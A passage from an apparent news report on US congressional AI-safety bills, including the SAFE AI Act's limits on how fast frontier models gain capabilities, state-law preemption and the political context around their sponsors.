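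Congress's proposals had become stronger since the summer. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, while none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which is close to the kind of pacing the July signatories wanted tools for. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and the three bills had only one Republican sponsor, Maloy.

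The researchers who spoke out in September may have helped bring about this change, along with the hacks and the elections. Democrats, who had led the calls for new rules, were due to take control of Congress in January. Although Trump had dismissed the danger, the White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Beyer said he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the SAFE AI Act from experts and safety leaders. If some of those experts don't reply, his staff could misread their silence as approval of the draft.
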